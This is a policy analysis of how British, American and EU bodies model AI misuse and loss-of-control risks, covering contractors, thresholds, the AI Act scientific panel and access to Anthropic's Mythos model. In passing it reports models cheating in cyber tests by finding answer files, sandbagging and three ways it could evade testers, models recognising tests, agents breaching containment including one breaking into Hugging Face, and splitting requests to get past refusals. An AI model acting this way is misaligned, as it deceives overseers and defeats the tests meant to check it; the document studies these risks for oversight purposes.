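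The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. In these tests, 88.5% of the answers scored low on direct usefulness and 67.5% scored low on the comparison with a web search. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of these came from downloadable models whose safety training had been weakened or removed. The institute concluded that text models give fraudsters only limited help. That is a fair summary of the average, but a gang can download the most helpful model, so the results for uncensored models are a better guide to the danger. The study also left out fake voices and videos, which many newer frauds depend on.

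Because refusals had such a large effect in the fraud tests, a threat model also needs to cover the ways around them. DSIT hired Faculty, a London company, for £298,630 to map the safeguards of selected closed AI systems for the institute, and how people might attack them (DSIT, 2024). The work ran from November 2024 to March 2025 under the title "Frontier AI Safeguards Threat Modelling Partnership", according to an earlier DSIT notice. In the ransomware case, such a map might show that the chatbot refuses to attack a network but will help if the gang splits the job into innocent-looking questions.

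To find out the most a model can do, the institute removes its safeguards. In one set of cyber tests, the AI Security Institute gave models access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. An analyst who uses these results in a threat model for the public version has to add the filters back as another stage.

The American centre seems to have published less about building threat models than about testing AI models. Its most relevant document, NIST's draft advice on measuring uplift, covers one step of the process. Like the British institute, the centre works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, as the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes.

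### From a test result to a yearly cost

The basic formula is short:

**expected yearly harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

Without AI, the ransomware gangs make 200 attempts a year and 0.5% succeed, which means one successful attack and £5 million of harm. When AI raises the success rate to 2%, four attacks succeed and cause £20 million of harm. If the higher success rate also attracts new gangs and the number of attempts doubles to 400, the harm rises to £40 million.

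Testing the AI model can inform only part of this calculation. It helps analysts estimate the 40% chance of taking over an administrator's account, and perhaps the chances of success at other stages if the institute tests those too. The number of attempts depends on how many gangs exist and what they want, so analysts have to estimate it from police reports and intelligence. They can ask insurers and past victims how much a successful attack costs. They have to judge for themselves whether AI will attract new gangs, although police can check that judgement later by counting attacks.

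Turning a test score into a probability also requires judgement. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test doesn't give a gang a 60% chance of breaking into a factory. Murray and colleagues name a task from the test and ask experts what a criminal group could probably achieve with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculates the harm each time, which produces a range of possible costs.

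The range of estimated harm can be wide. Suppose analysts think there are between 100 and 400 attempts a year, and that gangs with AI have between a 20% and a 60% chance of taking over the administrator's account. The yearly harm then ranges from £5 million if both numbers are at their lowest to £60 million if both are at their highest. The bottom of the range equals the harm without AI, so the analysts couldn't rule out that AI had made no difference to the total.

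An estimate can guide a decision once there is a threshold to compare it with. AI companies' safety frameworks often set thresholds using phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues consider too vague to enforce consistently. Other rules set numerical thresholds. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. California's AI law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

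Suppose that in the ransomware case officials decide to act once the expected harm reaches £15 million a year. If gangs make 200 attempts a year, the harm would reach that level when each attempt has a 30% chance of taking over the administrator's account. The institute could therefore set the AI model's threshold at the test score that experts associate with a 30% chance. But if gangs make 400 attempts, the right level is 15%, and a threshold set at 30% would trigger action far too late. Only the police and intelligence services can supply the number of attempts, so a developer that sets the threshold alone has to guess it.

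### Telling officials

Officials need to know what they can change as well as the size of the risk. In the ransomware case, with 200 attempts a year, AI raises the expected harm to £20 million. If manufacturers kept more copies of their files offline, so that gangs could destroy the backups only 5% of the time, the harm would fall to £4 million. If the AI model refused to help nine gangs in ten, and they had to manage without it, the harm would be £6.5 million. A minister who sees these figures might decide to spend money on backups before arguing with the developer about refusals, especially as backups also protect against gangs that use a different model.

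The AI Security Institute's job advert *AI Risk Analysis Lead* describes the people who would prepare such advice. The institute wanted someone to lead a Risk Assessment Team of up to three analysts, answer officials' questions and produce a quarterly report on the likelihood and impact of AI risks. Three analysts are few for six areas of risk, though they can draw on the technical teams. A quarterly report may also be too infrequent to keep up with AI progress. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

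Individual findings can also reach decision-makers. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed cybersecurity specialists in 2026, the British government sent a letter that cited the institute's tests, according to The Record. The institute had found Mythos better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before, but stressed that test results are hard to compare with real threats.

The institute has also paid for an outside review of how it assesses risk. DSIT gave SaferAI the £63,543 contract in October 2025 without competition, stating that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work (DSIT, 2025). SaferAI published its own method two months later, so SaferAI may have judged the institute partly by how closely the two approaches matched. But DSIT had few reviewers to choose from. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance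 of AI, found that few published risk models explain how AI hacking skills would lead to harm.

### Where the estimates are weak

Analysts often know little about attackers. Fraudsters conceal their crimes, and reports of AI-assisted fraud don't always name the model. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped someone find or exploit a flaw. In 2025, Murray and colleagues judged that there were too few reports of AI incidents to analyse statistically, so they relied on test scores.

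Comparison with a world without AI is also becoming harder. In the ransomware case, the 0.5% success rate comes from gangs that worked without AI. As more gangs use AI for routine tasks, investigators will find fewer attacks made without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers for experiments to estimate uplift.

Experts disagree widely about some of the numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave estimates for 50 combinations of risk factor and AI ability in a single ransomware scenario. Their estimates of AI's effect on probabilities were fairly close together. They differed much more about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would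 do, and the differences grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that level.

This pattern is partly mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But officials are still most uncertain about the numbers that model tests can't provide. Those numbers matter because, across the study's nine scenarios, none of the four factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage) consistently explained most of the increase in harm.

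Questioning experts took weeks or months, so the researchers also asked an AI model to play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures for the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times larger than the model's. For espionage by the most capable states, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI would reduce the harm, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original data. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and that seems right. The figures also date from autumn 2025, when the best models were much weaker than they are now.

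A further problem is that the stages of an attack are not independent. An AI model that is good at taking over administrators' accounts is probably also good at writing deceptive emails and working quickly. If it also raised the chance of getting into an employee's computer from 50% to 75%, and the chance of locking the files in time from 40% to 60%, the expected harm in the ransomware case would be £45 million instead of £20 million. To allow for this properly, analysts would have to estimate how each pair of numbers is related. A risk model with five numbers has ten pairs, and one with ten numbers has 45. Jackson and colleagues found that in most risk models the numbers are treated as independent.

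In July 2026 the institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate what AI models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). To compare models fairly over time, the institute limits each one to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but a criminal gang with money to spend has no such limit. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that without the limit the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task would have to be for them to fail. The longest task in the set would take a human expert twelve hours.

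Cheating distorts results in the other direction. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds the answer file passes without doing the hacking, so its score may exaggerate its skill, although finding hidden files is also a hacking skill. The institute treats its counts as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some cases.

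Tests are even less reliable if a model can recognise them. A model might *sandbag*, or perform badly on purpose to hide an ability. The institute's 2025 agenda described three ways sandbagging could get past testers. The model could misbehave so rarely that a few tests would miss it, wait until a date after the tests, or notice the test and do badly. At the end of 2025 the institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that any did so on their own, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

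Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on were concerned about using test scores in risk models, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested. This is a bigger problem for tests of whether an agent would break out of its limits than for tests of hacking skill. A model that recognises a hacking test may still do its best, but if an agent behaves well in a test that it recognises, testers can't safely assume that it will behave well at work. People who investigate incidents can face the same difficulty. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

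### Starting from failures of control

The formula is hardest to use for loss of control. Police can count last year's ransomware attacks, but there is no comparable record of runaway agents from before AI. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (March 2026), another job advert, described risk models for AI agents as far less developed than those for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. The institute was hiring a team to improve the agent models, turn them into instructions for its testers, and find protective measures the British government could take.

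For risks from autonomous systems, the institute uses techniques from nuclear power and aviation. One is the fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. Another is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for ways the people and machines that keep a system safe could fail to control it. STPA can identify accidents that involve no attacker or broken part, such as one where every component works as designed but a person acts on old information.

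*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. Next they ask how each control action, such as switching off a system, could become unsafe. Finally they work out why somebody might take the unsafe action.

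Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its pumps and gives an engineer the power to switch the agent off. The loss to avoid is homes without water. STPA asks about four ways in which the switch-off could go wrong:

- The engineer doesn't switch the agent off when it gives dangerous commands.
- The engineer switches it off while nothing else can run the pumps, so the pumps stop.
- The engineer switches it off too late.
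- The engineer switches it back on too soon, or leaves it off for too long.

The analysts then look for causes. The engineer might be late because the alarm appears on a screen that nobody watches at night, or because company rules require permission from a manager who is asleep. The screen might also show normal water pressure because the agent writes the pressure reports. The company could address these causes in its emergency plan by having the alarm ring somebody's telephone, giving the night engineer permission in advance, and measuring the pressure with a separate gauge. Staff could also practise running the pumps by hand. Mylius suggests using STPA to check the coverage of AI emergency procedures, capability thresholds and model tests.

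Some evidence suggests that STPA is worth the effort. Two Google engineers who tried it part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google judged that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That was the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the service was not an AI agent.

STPA can also produce more scenarios than anyone can prepare for. For a single AI agent inside one company, Mylius worked from a list of 18 hazards and found several unsafe versions of each control action. The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so analysts need other evidence to decide which to deal with first.

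The nuclear industry uses both approaches, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. Its engineers estimate the probabilities of thousands of accident sequences and study a limited set of accidents without assigning probabilities. The water company could similarly use counts of past attacks to decide how much to spend on ransomware protection, and rehearse switching off the agent even though nobody can say how often it will need to.

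## Where the AI Office gets its threat models

The British institute writes most of its own threat models. The AI Office's safety unit is less than half the size and also has to enforce the law, so the Office gets much of its threat modelling from outside. It pays research groups, collects risk assessments from AI companies and consults a panel of 60 scientists.

### The contractors

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with systemic risks (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). The tender (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032 in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice) has six lots. Four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination, which arise from how people and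 institutions use AI. The sixth funds software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents on complex tasks.

On the five risk lots, contractors first hold workshops with AI Office staff, where they produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. Then they build new tests that only the Commission can see, because a developer could train its model on a public test, by accident or on purpose, and make the score nearly meaningless. The contractors also fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure and report template for risk assessments. When the Office needs something more elaborate, it can order an uplift study or *red-teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

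The contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models, protective measures and incidents. If an agent breaks out of a company's test network, for example, the next briefing could prompt the Office to revise its loss-of-control scenarios. The notice doesn't mention contractors being on call during an emergency, and the on-demand services it describes are for evaluating models.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group's announcement, lists its partners and subcontractors. One partner, SecureBio, assesses biological threats. It says it will supply existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for scenarios that nobody has covered, and measure how well human experts do (SecureBio, 2026). The human scores matter because a model's score of 60% on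 a virology test could be far better or far worse than a working virologist's.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the sociotechnical lot until the end of 2028. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found in procurement records that, for loss of control, the Commission hired METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Epoch AI, which tracks developments in AI. Neither the newspaper nor the contractors' announcements name the winners of the cyber and agent-testing lots. FAR.AI is a subcontractor on the manipulation lot but does not say who leads it.

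| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Not named |
| 3 | Loss of control | METR, Epoch AI |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
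| 6 | Agent testing | Not named |

The budget is small for this much work. If all six lots last three years, as FAR.AI's does, the Commission is spending about €3 million a year, less than the British institute's budget for one month. The average lot would get €1.5 million in total, and a contract like the British government's £950,000 one for chemistry and biology tests would use up most of that. The Office can probably afford workshops and automated tests, but not many experiments with human volunteers.

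None of the contractors seems to have published a risk model or threshold from this work yet. The tests are meant to stay private, but the Office could publish the scenarios without spoiling the tests. Outside researchers could then check whether the contractors had missed an obvious route to a disaster.

### What the companies have to write

In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Therelevant chapter here, Safety and Security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed any of the code. The Act still applies to Meta's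 most capable models, so Meta has to satisfy the Office in some other way, and its scenarios may be harder to compare with those of other companies.

Signatories begin by identifying risks. They must always consider CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which are also the subjects of the tender's first four lots. They must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. For each risk they write scenarios of how the model could lead to harm. Under the Code, they decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, provided that both are appropriate. They then base risk models on the scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

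To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must describe the protective measures each tier will require. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, as long as the company explains its assumptions.

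Suppose a developer's best model can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert four hours, and the next tier starts at 16 hours. The length of the tasks the model can complete has to double twice. If it doubles every eight months, the British institute's first estimate, the developer will reach the tier in 16 months. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the revised estimate, the developer will get there in a little over nine. A developer that kept using the older figure would be almost seven months late with its safeguards, so the AI Office needs to know the assumptions behind a developer's forecast as well as the date it gives.

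The Office receives each signatory's safety framework, which contains the tiers and forecasts, and normally gets a report on each model by the time the company releases it. The Office can learn things from these documents that a contractor would struggle to find out, such as how an unreleased model performs. But each company chooses its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. A company that forecasts a late date also gives the Office less reason to press it to prepare. The contractors' thresholds should help, because the Office can compare them with the company's and ask about any large difference.

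The European Commission and four members of the European Parliament also disagree about how early in a model's life the law applies. The four members argue that it doesn't cover research, testing or development, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP story in The New Indian Express. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce it from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack. The Code does cover the period before release. This matters for threat models because OpenAI's agents caused their 2026 incidents during testing, and a scenario that started on release day would have missed them.

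### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That was ten months after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply and two months before the AI Office could enforce them. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) had set an application deadline of 14 September 2025.

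The panel advises the European Commission on how to test models and which ones to class as posing systemic risk. Most of its 60 members are academics, and all serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, an American AI policy researcher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

The scientific panel's strongest instrument is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for being classed as a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets those conditions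 if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also class a smaller model this way if it is capable enough, so an alert could bring a small but dangerous model under the stricter rules.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any panel member can start preparing an alert without being asked, but a majority of the panel (31 of 60) must vote to issue it. The vote could be quick, because the regulation provides for a silence procedure in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the company, test the model or request protective measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more evidence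 before accepting it as complete.

The Office can take all of these steps without an alert, so an alert's main effect is to force it to decide. That could matter if, as some critics suspect, Brussels is reluctant to confront American companies, because to avoid acting the Office would have to close a warning that most of its own experts supported. Alerts are too slow for an attack in progress. If panel members took a week to write and vote on one, the Office might not decide until three weeks after somebody noticed the danger. A member who learned that a chatbot was helping a gang attack waterworks would do better to phone the Office.

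The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention none. However, the regulation's list of what the panel must publish includes opinions and recommendations but not alerts, so the panel could have issued one without the public knowing.

The panel has influenced the Office less formally. On 9 October, more than two months after OpenAI's agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen about loss-of-control incidents. Panel members then supplied questions for the information requests the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and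 what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Complete answers would fill some of the gaps in analysts' record of runaway agents.

However, few panel members are allowed to see such answers. When the panel itself requests information from a company, 20 members have to support the request and the Office has to agree to it. Only the member in charge of the task and the colleagues assigned to it, normally two, can then read what the company sends. If the panel later votes on an alert about that company, most members will have to rely on what those members can tell them without breaking confidentiality.

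On 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on testing, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control. Contractors and companies have therefore had to supply most of the Office's threat modelling in 2026.

### Skill, dependence and conflicts of interest

Contractors give the Office skills that it has struggled to hire people for. METR and SecureBio already had tests, staff and experience with the leading models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that the Office has nowhere near enough staff. AFP put the Office's staff at around 125 in October, which is lower than the Commission's own count.

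Buying still took about eight months. The Commission advertised the contracts in May 2025 and awarded them late that year, and Technopolis began work in January 2026. At the British institute's revised rate, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete would have more than tripled in that time. The contracts should save more time from now on, because the Office can order a new test without running another tender.

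The main danger in relying on contractors is that the Office may be unable to judge their work. A risk model contains many choices, such as how to divide an attack into stages or which experts to question, and an official who has never built one may not notice a bad choice. Joint workshops should help, as should the tests and templates that the Office will keep when the contracts end. Its staff will need to learn how to update these by then, and the thresholds will soon be out of date if nobody at the Office can revise them.

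The same few organisations also advise several governments. SecureBio has a contract with the American centre. SaferAI has reviewed the British institute's risk assessment methods, and the institute helps fund METR. Sharing advisers spreads good methods quickly and saves money. But if the British institute and the AI Office reach the same conclusion about a risk, that may be because they consulted the same people. One group's mistake, such as treating the stages of an attack as independent, could enter several governments' estimates.

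Conflicts of interest are another worry, and METR is the clearest case because it works with the companies the AI Office supervises. METR says it has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. If the AI Office later asks whether Anthropic's monitoring is good enough, METR might have to judge safeguards it helped to improve.

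METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, and the AI Office's contract is only a small part of METR's income. However, the companies do give it a significant number of free tokens to run their models. Its work also depends on access that a company could withdraw after a harsh report. The AI Office could reduce this pressure by using its legal powers to get access for its contractors, so that their work for the Office doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Excluding everybody who has worked with a leading developer would be a mistake, because hardly anyone with comparable experience would be left.

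Panel members face stricter rules. They can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare other interests, which the Commission publishes. These rules don't stop a member from working for one of the AI Office's contractors. Adam Gleave sits on the panel, which advises the Office on testing methods, and is also chief executive of FAR.AI, which sells tests to the Office, as El Cronista's *UN* noted of his two roles. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, can keep Gleave away from any review of FAR.AI's work, but the Office then has to police a conflict between its own adviser and supplier.

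People at some contractors have also expressed strong views in public. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, said on a podcast that people should "freak out" about the danger from AI. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that regulators should use their new powers "actively and early". A company facing a fine would probably quote such remarks to argue that the threat model behind the decision was biased. People who study a danger for years usually form opinions about it, so the remarks are weak evidence of the quality of their work. The Office would have a stronger defence if it could show a court the assumptions behind each threshold and the effect of changing them.

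### Threat models for enforcement

According to the tender notice, the AI Office wants the contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. For this purpose, a threat model should show when a company's AI model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and whether the company has them. In the water company example, the AI Office would want to know how often the model can help a gang get from the office network to the pumps, and how often the developer's filters stop it.

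An emergency planner in Belgium would start from the same attack but ask which waterworks have pumps that somebody can reach from the office network, how long the tanks would last, and who can close the gang's account at night. FAR.AI, METR and Technopolis have no particular reason to find out, because the AI Office can't order a waterworks to rewire its pumps. The contractors may therefore study the developer's safeguards closely and give much less attention to the cheaper ones at the waterworks, even though better backups reduced the harm more than refusals did in the earlier ransomware example.

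Planners could still use much of what the contractors produce. A list of the stages of an attack, marking those that AI has recently made easier, would help them decide where to look for weaknesses. They don't need the private tests, and the AI Office could share the list without revealing any test questions. However, the tender notice does not mention national emergency planners as recipients, and the companies' reports contain trade secrets that the Office must protect.

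The scientific panel is not an easy way around this. It can help national market surveillance authorities only with their work under the AI Act. The Office has two weeks to decide on each request. A civil protection agency can't apply itself, and in the six countries that have not named a market surveillance authority, nobody can apply on its behalf.

The companies' forecasts may be the most useful documents for planners. If a developer expected its models to be able to carry out the whole attack on a waterworks by next autumn, water companies could spend the months before then separating their pumps from their office networks. Under the Code, the developer sends that forecast to the AI Office, but the Code does not require anyone to pass it on to the water companies.

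## Access to models and the sharing of findings between governments

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Officials elsewhere had to decide whether the software in their hospitals and waterworks needed urgent repairs, and most could rely only on Anthropic's account. A developer may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers, or play them down to avoid restrictions. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute (UK AISI), said in an interview that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Indian Express.

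The UK AISI published its own results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, six days after the announcement. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Officials could conclude that small organisations with poor security were in the most danger.

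Test results also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment like the pump controls at a waterworks. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts a month later. A tester therefore needs access to each new version.

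### Access by agreement

The main developers have voluntarily agreed to let the UK AISI test their models before release. Its staff measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. They send the results to the company, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The Indian Express reported that testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Developers have a practical reason to cooperate, because they would usually prefer to hear about such a weakness from the institute than from a criminal.

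The institute publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies. The developer decides which models to hand over and how early.

The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements, but it belongs to a government that blocked two of Anthropic's models in June. An American company would therefore take a bigger risk by refusing to let the centre test a model than by refusing the British institute.

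### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had two legal powers over providers of general-purpose models. One of them, under *Article 91* of the AI Act, lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider first. The provider must answer by the deadline. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if their answer is wrong.

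The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gave the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process first-hand. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The New Indian Express reported that the Commission had sent more than 30 requests by early October.

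The second power is to test the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can do this if a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at Union level. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Office consults the AI Board, where the member states sit.
2. If it wishes, it holds a structured dialogue about the company's own tests and safeguards.
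3. The Commission requests access, stating its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.
4. The Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model.

The Office can investigate a systemic risk without first sending an information request, which could save weeks. But it must always consult the Board, and Article 92 sets no time limit for this. The Board's full meetings are often two or three months apart, so in urgent cases the Office would presumably have to consult the members in writing.

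The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand a model's source code and its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and to have all the access the company's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed for this access so that a company can't comply with a connection too slow for proper testing. On paper, these powers go well beyond the British agreements, which don't give the institute information about how companies train their models.

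The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the company could learn the questions and train its next model on them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts by choosing members of the scientific panel directly, picking from a standing list or running a tender. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, so METR, which has worked with most of the leading developers, could still qualify. The company whose model is being tested can object in writing.

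The Office sets a deadline for access, which the company can ask to extend. Deadlines run from the next working day, so one set on a Friday evening starts on Monday. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but must first give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

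The AI Office's powers have gaps. For models that were on the market before August 2025, they don't apply until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. An official confirmed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't normally apply the rules while a company is still testing a model. The UK AISI's agreements therefore let it start testing earlier than the AI Office can usually require. If a company never offers a model in Europe, the Office may have no right to test it.

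The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that a testing platform was due by the end of 2026. To support its testing, the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The Office does not seem to have ordered an evaluation under Article 92 yet.

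### The European wait for Mythos

In April 2026, the UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos. The EU had no access, and its new legal powers would not take effect for another four months.

In May, OpenAI gave EU authorities access to its most advanced cybersecurity model, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

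Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join its Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could see into EU systems while European bodies used its model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This access was a reasonable concern because a record of unrepaired flaws in Europe's power grids would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

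In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide, and its staff abroad also lost access. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Fable 5 returned to general use, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The next day the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

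On 23 July the Commission was still negotiating and wanted tests that would not endanger essential infrastructure or let Anthropic obtain sensitive information, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

The dispute ended on 10 September, when the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) called this a partial success, because ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

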